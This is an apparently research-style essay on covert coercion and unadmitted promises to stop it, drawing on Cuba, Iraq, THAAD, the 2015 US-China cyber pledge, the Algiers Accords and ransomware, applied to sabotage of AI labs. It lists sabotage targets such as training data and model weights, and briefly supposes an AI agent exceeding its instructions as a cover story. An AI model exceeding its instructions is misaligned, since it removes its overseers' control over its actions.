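On 17 March 1963 Cuban exiles in a small boat fired on the *L'gov*, a Soviet cargo ship in a Cuban port, and later boasted of the attack at a press conference in Washington. On 26 March another group attacked the *Baku* as it loaded sugar. *Telegram 2422 from Moscow, March 27* (1963) preserves a Soviet note protesting that American support for the raiders contradicted the agreement that had settled the missile crisis.

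Moscow also complained privately. In *Message From the Soviet Ministry of Foreign Affairs to the Soviet Ambassador*, the ministry instructed its ambassador to tell Robert Kennedy that the United States could not escape responsibility for the raids by disapproving of them, because the CIA supplied the raiders, who had bases in Florida and Puerto Rico. The ministry had also noticed that American officials objected to the raids for being "ineffective", which might suggest that better-prepared raids would be welcome.

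This was a shrewd reading, although Washington had not ordered these attacks and found them embarrassing. The exiles had ignored the CIA, which had been urging them to coordinate with it. After the attack on the *Baku*, the administration announced a crackdown, and British authorities caught some of the raiders in the Bahamas. In his April *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called the incidents "private attacks", promised to halt them and repeated that he had no intention of invading.

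Around the same time, his advisers were discussing a new sabotage programme. Minutes of the Special Group (1963), the committee that reviewed covert operations, show that the programme won approval on 19 June. The CIA's director offered to report on it every two weeks, and the committee agreed that he need not do so in writing.

Desmond FitzGerald, the new head of the CIA's Cuba operations, briefed Secretary of State Dean Rusk on the plan on 21 June and wrote up the meeting in *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). Either the agency or exile groups would carry out two or three hit-and-run raids a month from mid-July. The exile groups would operate from outside the United States, and the CIA would hide American involvement as far as it could. Rusk wanted to present the raids as retaliation for Castro's subversion elsewhere in Latin America. He also remarked that they would begin while the American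 envoy Averell Harriman was in Moscow.

The uncontrolled raids of March made these planned ones easier to deny. Moscow had already heard Kennedy describe boat attacks by exiles as private, and a CIA-backed raid would look much the same. Kennedy could even argue that he was keeping his April promise to stop attacks that broke American law, because the new groups would launch theirs from other countries.

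American officials had become used to defining force narrowly. In *Memorandum from Read to McGeorge Bundy, December 12* (1963), a State Department official forwarded a list of ways to put more pressure on Cuba "short of use of force". The first was air attacks on important economic sites by exiles, whom the CIA would equip in a way that let the government plausibly deny involvement. A state that signed a promise not to use force against an AI laboratory could likewise define force to exclude many hostile acts, including the kinds of cyberattack it would be most likely to choose.

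### An ending that nobody announced

After succeeding Kennedy in November 1963, Lyndon Johnson first told his advisers that they needed "more aggressive policies" towards Cuba, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The CIA's *Meeting with the President on Cuba at 1100 on 19 December 1963* (1963) records that he postponed any sizeable operation that day, mostly to avoid disturbing negotiations with Latin American governments over a cache of arms found in Venezuela. From May 1964 he cut the programme back step by step.

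None of these reasons involved the 1962 pledge. Cuba and the Soviet Union received no notice that the raids were ending, and exiles could still attack without American help, so the decline would have looked temporary to the Cuban government.

Moscow nevertheless kept its side of the bargain. The missiles did not return, and Soviet troops continued to leave during the spring of 1963, while the raids were at their most provocative. In August 1970 the Soviet government complained of new sabotage attempts by exiles in the United States, but confirmed in the same note, which the CIA has since declassified, that it would continue to respect the understanding. A few weeks later the two governments quarrelled over a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos on Cuba's south coast. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger reports telling the Soviet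 ambassador that he considered the base a violation, but would treat the matter as a training exercise if the ships left.

The Cuban case is evidence that a bargain can survive continued hidden pressure. Khrushchev had mainly wanted to prevent an invasion, and no invasion came. The raids hurt Cuba far more than the Soviet Union, which had made the concession. Sending the missiles back would also have risked another nuclear crisis. An AI developer, by contrast, would suffer the sabotage itself, and it could restart a training run much more easily than Khrushchev could ship missiles past the American navy.

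### Iraq: no relief for disarming

After the Gulf War of 1991, a Security Council resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. Its paragraph 22 provided for sanctions to end once Iraq had disarmed. The United States also wanted Saddam Hussein removed from power. President George H. W. Bush authorised covert action against him in 1991, and in 1996 Iraqi security services broke up a CIA-backed coup plot.

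Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and Pauly uses the recordings to trace how Saddam lost hope of relief over several years. In August 1991 he was already telling his advisers that the enemy had decided to hurt Iraq and that no concession would lessen the harm. He claimed to have given up everything without getting even a piece of bread in return.

Saddam's government still acted as though sanctions relief were possible. In November 1993 it accepted long-term monitoring of its weapons sites, which it had resisted for two years, because it expected this to end the sanctions, but they stayed in place. In 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for relief, but this also failed. When inspectors returned to questions about missiles in early 1995, he complained that a file could hardly be closed if people kept looking for its key.

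The turning point came in August 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and talked to inspectors. Assuming that its secrets were out, the Iraqi government packed documents into boxes, left them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. A later CIA study judged this a real attempt to disclose the programmes while saving face. At the time, though, the discovery persuaded Western governments that Iraq was a skilled liar and probably had more to hide.

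Pauly concludes that by the end of 1995 Iraq's leaders had decided that compliance would not bring relief. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said publicly that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and in October Congress made the overthrow of Saddam's government official policy. Saddam told his colleagues that Iraq had no forbidden weapons left, "not even one screw". Shortly afterwards, in December, American and British aircraft and missiles struck Iraq for four days.

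The inspections had become part of the hidden pressure. After Kamil's defection, inspectors began investigating how Iraq concealed its weapons, which led them to the security organisations that also protected Saddam. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the inspection teams as cover for equipment that eavesdropped on the Iraqi military, without the United Nations agency's knowledge. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and some of its accusations now looked correct. Any AI developer that has to admit inspectors from a hostile state could cite this episode.

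Iraq is an imperfect example of a broken promise. It secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991, along with records that could have proved the destruction, so other governments could not tell that it had complied. An AI developer that quietly deleted a forbidden model and its logs would face the same problem. Iraq also lied repeatedly about its past programmes, which gave sincere foreign officials a reason to keep up the sanctions.

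The recordings do not isolate the effect of covert action either. In the passages Pauly quotes, Saddam and his advisers mostly discuss sanctions, inspectors and American elections. They could have lost hope of relief without knowing of any coup plot. Pauly also acknowledges that his theory does not explain why Saddam let inspectors return in 2002, when he had less reason than ever to expect relief.

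Rolf Ekéus, who led the inspections until 1997, later said that his biggest problem had been persuading the Iraqis to cooperate, because American leaders were politically unable to lift the sanctions. For most of the decade, then, better wording or tighter control of agents would not have solved the problem, because the United States, the coalition's strongest member, did not intend to deliver what the resolution offered.

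### South Korea: sanctions that did not officially exist

In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American system for shooting down North Korean missiles. China objected that the system's radar could also see into Chinese territory. Over the next year Korean pop stars and dramas disappeared from Chinese stages and screens, and Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea. Citing fire-safety violations, inspectors closed most of the supermarkets in China owned by Lotte, the Korean company that had given up a golf course for the THAAD site. The number of Chinese visitors to South Korea fell from about eight million in 2016 to just over four million in 2017.

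Beijing denied imposing any sanctions and spoke of the feelings of the Chinese public. Darren Lim and Victor Ferguson (2022), in *Informal Economic Sanctions*, use the dispute to define informal sanctions, in which a government deliberately disguises its coercion. Unlike with a formal sanction, the government doesn't publish what it is restricting or what would end the restrictions, so the target has to work out both from what happens to its companies.

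South Korea made a limited concession on 30 October 2017. Its foreign minister told parliament that the government was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join the American missile defence network and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. The next day China and South Korea announced that they would return their exchanges to normal. Their statement did not mention any restrictions, since China had never admitted to any. South Korea called the three points a description of existing policy, while Chinese officials called them commitments.

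The restrictions then ended at different times. In late November 2017, travel agencies in Beijing and the province of Shandong began selling group tours again, reportedly on condition that the tours avoided Lotte's hotels and shops. Agencies elsewhere followed in 2018. Lotte gave up waiting and sold its Chinese supermarkets that year. China approved a new Korean video game in December 2020, the first in almost four years. It fully reopened group travel to South Korea only in August 2023, after a pandemic that had stopped most tourism anyway. Large concerts by Korean pop groups had still not returned to mainland China by 2025.

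Part of this delay probably occurred because the pressure was informal. When a government repeals a published sanction, every customs officer and company can read the notice, but an order that was never written down can't be repealed this way. A travel agent who knows of a ban only through rumour has to wait for word that it has ended, and a local official gains little by being the first to approve a Korean concert. A supermarket closed on fire-safety grounds still needs a fire inspector's approval to reopen, even if everyone knows the closure was political.

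China may also have held back some relief on purpose. THAAD was still in South Korea, so China's original demand remained unmet, and the remaining restrictions gave Seoul a reason not to expand the system. A Korean company could not easily distinguish deliberate pressure from bureaucratic caution or the ordinary loss of customers to Chinese rivals.

Sabotage of an AI project should be quicker to call off because it involves far fewer people, but its effects could still linger. A developer might discover corrupted training data months after the saboteur had stopped, and insiders who had been paid or threatened might keep obstructing the work until someone told them to stop.

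### Telling the causes apart

Hidden pressure outlasted these concessions for at least four reasons. In Iraq, the main reason was insincerity. In Cuba, Washington lost control of some agents and exiles in late 1962 and early 1963, then took advantage of its narrow promise to resume the pressure. In South Korea, the restrictions ended slowly, perhaps with some deliberate delay.

The remedies differ by case. A broader promise would have helped Moscow in June 1963, when American officials were relying on the distinction between raids and invasion. It would not have stopped the Matahambre raid, which called for better communications with the agents. Where agents may be out of contact, the parties could agree on a grace period during which the target would not treat a further attack as a breach. A grace period would have been a mistake for Iraq, which would only have waited longer for relief that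 was not coming.

The pattern of harm can help a target work out why it continues after a concession. Attacks by agents who missed the order to stop should end within weeks, as the last teams finish or their enemies catch them. If the coercer is slowly unwinding the pressure, improvement should be uneven, but there should be no new victims. If it is exploiting a narrow promise, one kind of attack may disappear while another grows. New demands after each concession suggest that the coercer never meant to stop, but they may also mean that the concession revealed something alarming, as Kamil's defection did.

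These signs are easy to fake. The CIA's plan of June 1963 depended on making American raids look like the work of exiles whom Washington could not control. A saboteur of AI projects could likewise blame criminals, patriotic hackers or an AI agent that had exceeded its instructions. The target might then give a grace period to the government directing the attacks.

### The endings that leave no trace

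These cases, like Iran's, are a poor guide to how often hidden pressure outlasts a concession, because people study the episodes that went wrong. When a government keeps a secret promise, no scandal follows, the target may never mention the matter, and the officials who ordered the pressure to stop may have written nothing down.

Suppose 100 targets of covert pressure make concessions, and the coercer stops in 70 cases and continues in 30. If outsiders eventually learn of 10% of the cases where the coercer stopped and 60% of those where it continued, they will know of seven cases where it stopped and 18 where it continued. The coercer will have continued in 72% of the cases they know of, compared with 30% of all cases.

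Exposed cases can also understate how often promises are broken. A campaign that continues through faulty parts and unexplained fires may never be discovered, and the target may believe the promise was kept. If outsiders learned of only two of the 30 continued campaigns, the apparent rate of bad faith would be 22%. Exposed cases probably overstate the true rate, but nobody knows how many broken promises go undetected.

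Which records historians can see also depends on accidents of history. Many of the papers on Mongoose are public because Congress passed a law in 1992 to release records connected with Kennedy's assassination. Historians can listen to Saddam's meetings because American forces captured the tapes after the invasion of 2003. The effects of China's restrictions on South Korea are visible in published tourism figures, but China's internal instructions remain secret. If the CIA's files had stayed closed, historians might not know about Johnson's gradual retreat from sabotage, one of the few documented cases of such a campaign simply being wound down.

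## Have states kept promises to stop things they denied doing?

A government can promise not to do something without admitting that it has ever done it. If states have kept such promises, denial may be less of an obstacle to assurance than the cases of Cuba and Iraq suggest. Most of these promises are public, so outsiders know when to start watching and can notice when a promise is kept as well as when it is broken. Since 1981, the denied conduct has in some cases fallen sharply for a year or more, but it has seldom stopped altogether, and it had sometimes begun to fall before the government made its promise.

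### China and commercial hacking

For years hackers in China stole trade secrets from American companies, and the Chinese government denied involvement. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing from companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions against people and companies involved in such theft, and that summer newspapers reported that he was preparing to use them against China. *A New Old Threat*, by Segal and Laskai, recounts that the sanctions would have overshadowed President Xi Jinping's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent a senior Communist Party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

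On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, but neither admitted to past theft. In The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama says the United States does not spy for commercial gain, and Xi says China "strongly opposes and combats" the theft of commercial secrets. Because the pledge bound both sides equally, Xi could make it without appearing to accept the American accusation.

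No third country guaranteed the pledge. Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* describes a joint dialogue, due to meet twice a year, in which officials would review how well each side responded to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Obama accepted that Xi could not answer for all 1.3 billion Chinese. He said the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and kept the sanctions available for both past and future hacking.

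Private security companies supplied most of the public evidence. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviews 72 groups the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counts 262 break-ins, 182 of them into American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. In Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers say China appeared to be keeping its word.

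However, FireEye dates the decline from mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Lawfare puts the monthly count at under 10 from autumn 2015, so the pledge can explain little of the fall, though it may have helped keep the number low. FireEye gives several other reasons for the decline. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign punished officers who used state resources for their own purposes. Security researchers had also publicly exposed Chinese operations.

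American pressure is another possible cause, since the decline began soon after the indictments. If the indictments mattered, the pledge came at the end of a decline that the threat of punishment had already started. Governments probably find it easiest to renounce conduct they are already cutting back.

FireEye counted break-ins rather than commercial thefts. Between September 2015 and June 2016 it still saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In early 2016 one group returned to an American software company it had first entered in 2012. It looked at files on a navigation project but copied nothing out of the network. Another left a back door in the systems of an American healthcare organisation. A promise not to steal doesn't clearly forbid either act, but a victim that discovered one would reasonably fear that theft was about to resume.

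The motive for a theft is also hard to establish. FireEye points out that navigation technology could serve an army or a company, and that outsiders can't tell which one it was stolen for without knowing who eventually used it. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* argues that the pledge covers only theft meant to give companies a competitive advantage, because both governments wanted to remain free to steal intellectual property for other purposes.

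The hackers may also have become harder to detect, or switched to targets in other countries. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a report by the security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016.

By 2018 American officials said China had broken its promise. In March a report by the US Trade Representative, quoted by Asia Times, found that China "continues its policy and practice" of using cyber intrusions to obtain commercial information. In Defense One's *China Is Still Stealing America's Business Secrets, US Officials Say* (2018), William Evanina, the head of American counterintelligence, said the deal had produced only a "lull". In C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018), Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency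 said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and its behaviour had worsened over the previous year.

But Joyce also told reporters that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, according to the South China Morning Post. Other experts disputed the Trade Representative's finding. Christopher Painter, the State Department's former cyber coordinator, told Inside Cybersecurity that the agreement still made sense for China, partly because China had accepted similar language with other countries.

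Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the renewed theft. China may never have intended to stop, only to avoid getting caught, and may have moved the work from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security. Alternatively, it may have kept the bargain for about two years, until the Trump administration's tariffs and investment restrictions left it with little to gain from doing so. Both explanations are consistent with a fall in visible intrusions followed by a partial recovery.

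Any restraint has since largely disappeared. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes a continuing Chinese campaign of cyber intrusions, insider theft and disguised technology transfer. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike reported a 150% rise in espionage attacks and a 300% rise in targeted industrial cyberattacks from 2024 to 2025. These figures do not separate commercial theft from other spying, so they cannot show how many attacks broke the 2015 pledge.

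The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* reports that some analysts argued China had not laid down a "costly marker", because it never admitted the earlier hacking. An admission would have made the promise more convincing, but China would probably have refused. For a time, the risk of sanctions may have given the promise some of the credibility that an admission would have added.

### The American pledge not to intervene in Iran

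The Algiers Accords of January 1981 ended the crisis in which Iran had held 52 Americans hostage for more than a year. Iran wanted the United States to promise to stop interfering in its affairs. It had good reason to ask, because the CIA had helped overthrow its prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, in 1953, and the American government did not publicly acknowledge its part until many years later.

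In November 1979 Iran's foreign minister, Abolhasan Banisadr, demanded that the United States end its interference and apologise for its "crimes", which would have meant admitting to them. A year later Iran's parliament asked only for a pledge about the future, though its resolution still asserted that America had always interfered. The American negotiator, Warren Christopher, objected even to a promise to refrain "from now on", because it implied that something would change. In the final text, the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria*, the United States pledges that non-intervention "is and from now on will be" its policy.

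When Iran complained in 1996 that the United States had broken its pledge, the United States argued in its statement of defence that the word "is" confirmed an existing policy. On that reading, the diplomatic, military and economic measures it was already taking in 1981 were consistent with the pledge by definition. A state that promised to continue its policy of not sabotaging AI projects would create the same problem. A target that knew about past sabotage would learn only that the state did not count those acts as sabotage.

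Algeria vouched for the accords to some extent. According to the Government of Algeria's *General Declaration*, it consulted both sides and then announced the commitments in its own name. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria* (1981) shows that, two days after President Reagan took office, Algeria asked for clarification following American officials' remarks about carrying out the agreements. Either party could also take a dispute about the accords to a tribunal in The Hague.

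Other promises in the same accords were much easier to check. The United States agreed to revoke the trade sanctions it had imposed during the crisis, and President Carter did so by published order on the day of the agreement. Iran has not disputed this. The pledge of non-intervention, by contrast, did not list forbidden acts or provide a way to measure compliance.

American newspapers reported in the 1980s that the CIA was paying Iranian exile groups. In late 1995 they reported that Congress and the White House had agreed to set aside about $18 million for covert action against Iran. Iran took the matter to the tribunal in August 1996, and the United States replied that, as far as it knew, Iran had never before accused it of breaking the pledge. The sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme came later.

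In its defence, the United States argued that the pledge was a political statement with no legal force, and that even a binding pledge would not cover economic measures or responses to Iran's conduct abroad. It also called Iran's allegations about covert action vague and unproven, and argued that such grave charges required especially strong proof. Any victim of secret action would find that standard hard to meet, because the state that carried out the action holds most of the proof.

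Aceris Law's *Could Iran Bring the U.S. to Arbitration Over Its Iran Strikes?* (2026) takes the opposite view of the law. The accords allow arbitration over "any provision", which suggests the parties meant the pledge to have legal effect, and the pledge applies "from now on", with no end date. The law firm thinks the American attack of February 2026 may have breached the pledge, because American leaders urged Iranians during the attack to take over their government. But it doubts the United States would take part in a case or obey a ruling.

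More precise wording might not have helped. In its defence the United States contrasted the Algiers pledge with a 1988 agreement between Pakistan and Afghanistan, which listed 13 kinds of interference that each side promised to avoid. Pakistan had spent years passing weapons to Afghan guerrillas while denying it. George Shultz, then the American secretary of state, recalls in his memoirs that Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, told Reagan that Pakistan would keep sending weapons and lie about it. The shipments continued, and the United States, which had guaranteed the agreement along with the Soviet Union, was supplying the weapons.

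### Pakistan and the crossings into Kashmir

In December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed militant groups based in Pakistan and moved hundreds of thousands of troops towards the border. Pakistan said it gave militants in Indian-administered Kashmir only moral, political and diplomatic support. In May 2002 another attack killed more than 30 people at Kaluchak, many of them relatives of Indian soldiers, and war between the two nuclear-armed states seemed possible.

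On 6 June Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, met Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. American officials then told India that Musharraf had promised to permanently end infiltration across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. When Musharraf described the promise to *Newsweek* later that month, it was narrower. He said he had assured President Bush that nothing was happening across the line, but would not guarantee that nothing would happen for years.

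An intermediary can make it easier for a state to promise to stop something it denies doing, because the two governments do not have to agree on the promise's wording in public. In this case, India heard that something would stop for good, while Musharraf had committed himself to a statement about the present that implied no past wrongdoing.

Indian and American officials agreed that infiltration fell that summer but did not stop, and Indian officials soon reported that it was rising again. India's home ministry estimated about 2,400 infiltrations in 2001, 1,500 in 2002, 1,400 in 2003 and 540 in 2004. The ministry had an interest in the result, and people who cross a mountain border secretly are hard to count. The South Asia Terrorism Portal, a database that an Indian research institute compiles mainly from press reports, records about 4,500 deaths from the conflict in 2001, 3,000 in 2002,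 2,500 in 2003 and 1,800 in 2004.

Both series fell by at least a third in the year of the assurance, but the yearly totals can't show how much of the fall came after June, and violence also depends on how hard the Indian army is fighting. Infiltration fell most steeply in 2004, after several other changes. The two armies had agreed a ceasefire in November 2003, militants had twice tried to kill Musharraf that December, and India was completing a fence along the line. In January 2004 Musharraf also publicly promised not to let anyone use territory under Pakistan's control to support terrorism. The assurance of 2002 may have helped prevent a war, but it did not end the infiltration.

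### Iran, Saudi Arabia and the Houthis

In September 2019 drones and missiles struck two Saudi oil sites and briefly halved the country's oil production. The Houthis, a Yemeni movement that had been fighting a Saudi-led coalition since 2015, claimed responsibility. Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility and also denied arming the Houthis.

Iran and Saudi Arabia restored diplomatic relations in Beijing on 10 March 2023. Their joint statement with China affirmed respect for sovereignty and non-interference in internal affairs, but did not mention attacks or weapons. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing American and Saudi officials, that Iran had also agreed to stop arming the Houthis. If so, the public text let Iran agree to stop without admitting that it had armed them, and China's role gave Iran a reason to avoid an embarrassing breach.

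Attacks on Saudi territory were easy to observe. The coalition counted 430 ballistic missiles and 851 armed drones that the Houthis launched at Saudi Arabia between 2015 and the end of 2021. These attacks almost ceased after a truce in Yemen in April 2022, nearly a year before the Beijing agreement, so most of the improvement came before the promise, as with Chinese hacking. Attacks stayed rare afterwards. A drone attack near the border killed several Bahraini coalition soldiers in September 2023, but it did not restart the war.

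Iran kept its reported promise about weapons less well. In January 2024, American forces seized Iranian-made missile parts from a boat they said was bound for the Houthis, who were by then attacking ships in the Red Sea. Iran seems to have tolerated or encouraged restraint where Saudi Arabia could see every breach, while continuing the weapons shipments, which were easier to hide.

The agreement survived Iran's war with Israel in June 2025. The war that began in February 2026 tested it differently, because Iran was fighting the United States, which keeps forces in Saudi Arabia. What a state does openly in wartime is weak evidence about whether it would keep a promise to restrain attacks it can deny.

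### Iran's weapons research

In the 2015 nuclear talks, Iran was the target of coercion and also the state making a promise about conduct it did not admit, since the agreement let it keep denying its past weapons research. Secretary of State John Kerry said in June 2015 that the United States already knew what Iran had done and was concerned with what Iran would do next. Pauly's chapter on Iran is titled "We Knew That They Knew We Knew".

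Iran and the IAEA agreed on a timetable for answering the remaining questions by the end of the year. In December the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and had done some further work after that. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009. The agency's board closed the inquiry although Iran still denied the work.

The board could do this because the main limits in the nuclear agreement did not depend on Iran's account of its past. Inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh enriched uranium whether or not Iran had ever wanted a bomb. They repeatedly found that Iran was observing those limits, until it began to exceed them in 2019.

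In the agreement, Iran also explicitly promised not to do work it denied having done, including simulating nuclear explosions on computers and developing certain kinds of detonator for a weapon. Such work can take place in an ordinary office, and in 2017 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that the agency had limited means of checking this part of the agreement. No proven breach of this promise became public while the agreement was in force, but that is much weaker evidence of compliance than a count of centrifuges.

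Questions about Iran's past nuclear work resurfaced after the settlement. The archive that Israel stole in 2018 held few surprises, but it helped direct inspectors to undeclared sites, where they found traces of uranium that Iran did not credibly explain. The dispute lasted for years, and on 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day. New evidence can undermine a settlement without a confession, because a state that denied everything has to explain each discovery or admit that it lied.

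### What the better-kept promises had in common

| Promise | How others could check | Who stood behind it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to Iran, 1981 | No agreed measure | Algeria, with a tribunal for disputes | Further covert programmes |
| Pakistan to Afghanistan, 1988 | A small UN mission | The United States and the Soviet Union | Weapons kept flowing |
| Pakistan to India, 2002 | Estimates by India's government | American officials | A partial fall, then a larger one after other changes |
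| China to the United States, 2015 | Counts by private companies | Nobody | Few visible intrusions for about two years |
| Iran to six powers and the EU, 2015 | International inspectors | The UN Security Council | Main limits kept until 2019 |
| Iran to Saudi Arabia, 2023 | Visible attacks, hidden shipments | China | Few attacks, but shipments continued |

States kept their promises best where a third party could measure the result. The same pattern appears within single agreements. Iran's visible restraint towards Saudi Arabia lasted longer than its reported promise about weapons, and the United States lifted its published sanctions in 1981 but kept its freedom to act in secret. Having a guarantor made less difference. The China pledge had no guarantor, and the guarantors of the 1988 agreement included a government that was helping to break it.

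The risk of exposure and punishment also seems to have mattered. China faced sanctions just before a summit, Pakistan faced an Indian army on its border, and Iran could expect international sanctions to return if inspectors caught it cheating. In 1981 the stronger state made the promise, and Iran had little power to punish a breach once it had released the hostages. A state able to coerce a rival by sabotage may also face little punishment for breaking its promise, unless the rival can restart its AI project quickly.

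Six cases are too few to establish any of this. Suppose states kept three of the six promises fairly well. A feature that had no effect and appeared in three cases at random would match those three exactly one time in 20. Anyone who checked ten unrelated features of this kind would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one match. Which promises count as kept is also a matter of judgement, and if the Kashmir assurance were counted among them, independent measurement would no longer match the group exactly.

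These promises also differ from the one a target of sabotage would want. Most concerned espionage, weapons research or armed proxies. No state in these cases sabotaged a project to force its closure and then promised to stop once the owner complied. The attacks on Saudi Arabia come closest, since they were meant to hurt the kingdom until it changed its policy in Yemen.

A saboteur may be more likely to keep its promise to stop than a government that promises to stop stealing trade secrets or arming an ally. Such a government loses something useful every month it keeps its word, while a saboteur whose only demand has been met loses much less by stopping. The saboteur may still keep its access to the target's systems, as some of the Chinese groups appear to have done in American networks after 2015.

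## What could make an unadmitted promise to stop AI sabotage believable?

A saboteur that admits nothing can still send private messages, use an intermediary, sign a general pledge, put an end date in its malware or give up its access to the target's computers. Each step makes a promise to stop more believable only if a state that meant to stop would be more willing to take it than one that meant to continue.

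In the earlier example, the target starts with a 50% doubt that the sabotage will end and complies only if that doubt falls below 40%. The odds it gives to the sabotage continuing must therefore fall from 1 to 1 to below 2 to 3. A signal achieves this if an insincere saboteur would be less than two-thirds as likely to send it as a sincere one. This requirement is fairly modest, but a signal that requires no sacrifice can't meet it, because an insincere saboteur would send it just as readily.

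### Messages that admit nothing

Governments sometimes keep promises they made in secret, as the United States did when it removed its missiles from Turkey after the Cuban missile crisis. But that promise was easy to check and didn't require the United States to confess to anything.

A saboteur can avoid confessing by talking only about the future. Its envoy might say that nothing will interfere with the target's data centres after 1 March, much as companies settle lawsuits without admitting liability. The target then has to decide whether the envoy speaks for the people doing the damage. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment for the key, have a similar problem and often unlock a file or two for free to show that they hold the key. A state's envoy could likewise show a link to the saboteurs by predicting a harmless change that will appear on one of the target's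 computers on a particular day.

Such a demonstration proves that the envoy has some control over at least one team of hackers, though not that they will stop. The saboteur loses that piece of access and gives the target evidence it could publish. The target has a reason not to publish it, since doing so would also reveal that it was negotiating under pressure, but this reason may disappear if the two governments fall out. A later leader of the coercing state can also disown a promise that nobody can cite in public.

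A third state can act as guarantor and make the promise last longer by keeping a signed copy and threatening to release it after a breach. The drawback for the saboteur is that another government learns the secret. The guarantor usually can't tell a sabotaged training run from a faulty one unless it has good intelligence or the target opens its records. If it depends on the saboteur for trade or protection, it may also choose to treat the evidence as inconclusive. A guarantor is therefore more useful as a witness and custodian than as an enforcer.

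A mutual pledge of non-interference is the easiest promise to make, because it binds both governments and names no past act. Because it is so easy to make, it is weak evidence of sincerity, and it is mainly useful for defining what counts as a breach. A useful pledge for AI would start on a fixed date, cover proxies, specify whether spying may continue, and list forbidden acts such as tampering with training data, model weights, cooling and power. The text should not imply that current conduct is already satisfactory, as the American pledge to Iran did in 1981 by presenting non-intervention as existing policy.

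### What ransomware gangs learned about keeping promises

The WannaCry hackers of 2017 made little effort to unlock their victims' files, and after a week they had collected only $95,000, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. They took payments at a few shared Bitcoin addresses, so they could not easily tell who had paid. NotPetya, which spread a month later, looked like ransomware but had no key that could restore the files. In 2019 the mayor of Baltimore refused to pay $76,000 to another gang, partly because nobody could guarantee the city would get its files back.

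Professional ransomware gangs earned more by protecting their reputations. Coveware, an American company that negotiates with them, reported that 98% of companies that paid a ransom in the last quarter of 2019 received a working decryption tool. New victims could look up how a gang had treated earlier ones, so a gang that cheated would collect fewer ransoms.

The gangs were much less reliable about stolen data. Around 2020 many began copying files before locking them and charging a second fee not to publish them. Coveware reported in 2020 that the Sodinokibi gang had extorted victims again within weeks of being paid, threatening to release the same data. Another gang, Conti, had shown victims fake files as proof of deletion. When British police and their partners seized the servers of the LockBit gang in 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid.

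A ransomware gang's reputation does much more to support its promise to decrypt files than its promise to delete stolen ones, because a victim can test a decryption tool in an hour but can never be sure that every copy of a file has been deleted. A promise to stop sabotage resembles the promise to delete, since the target is waiting for something not to happen.

Even an established reputation offers no assurance when its owner plans to retire. In March 2024 the owner of Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, paid a $22 million ransom to a gang called ALPHV. The gang's leaders kept the money instead of sharing it with the partner who had carried out the attack, then shut down. The partner still had the data, and in April a second gang demanded another payment for it.

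States already use lasting pseudonyms. Since 2021 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow has claimed attacks on Iranian petrol stations, steelworks and a bank. Iran and many outside specialists blame Israel, which has not acknowledged the group. After disabling petrol stations in December 2023, the group said it had warned the emergency services and deliberately spared some stations. A government can therefore claim restraint under a pseudonym while admitting nothing. It could also sign its messages with a cryptographic key to show the target that they all come from the same author.

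A reputation for keeping promises would restrain a state less than it restrains a gang. A gang may deal with hundreds of victims a year, while a state might coerce a rival over AI only once or twice. Suppose that the pseudonym's reputation is worth 50 to the state in future disputes and that one more attack is worth 30. If the target would certainly trace a breach, the state keeps its promise. If the target has only a 40% chance of tracing it, the expected loss is 20, which is less than the gain from attacking, so the state attacks. The state can also attack under another name and preserve the first one's reputation.

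### Malware with an expiry date

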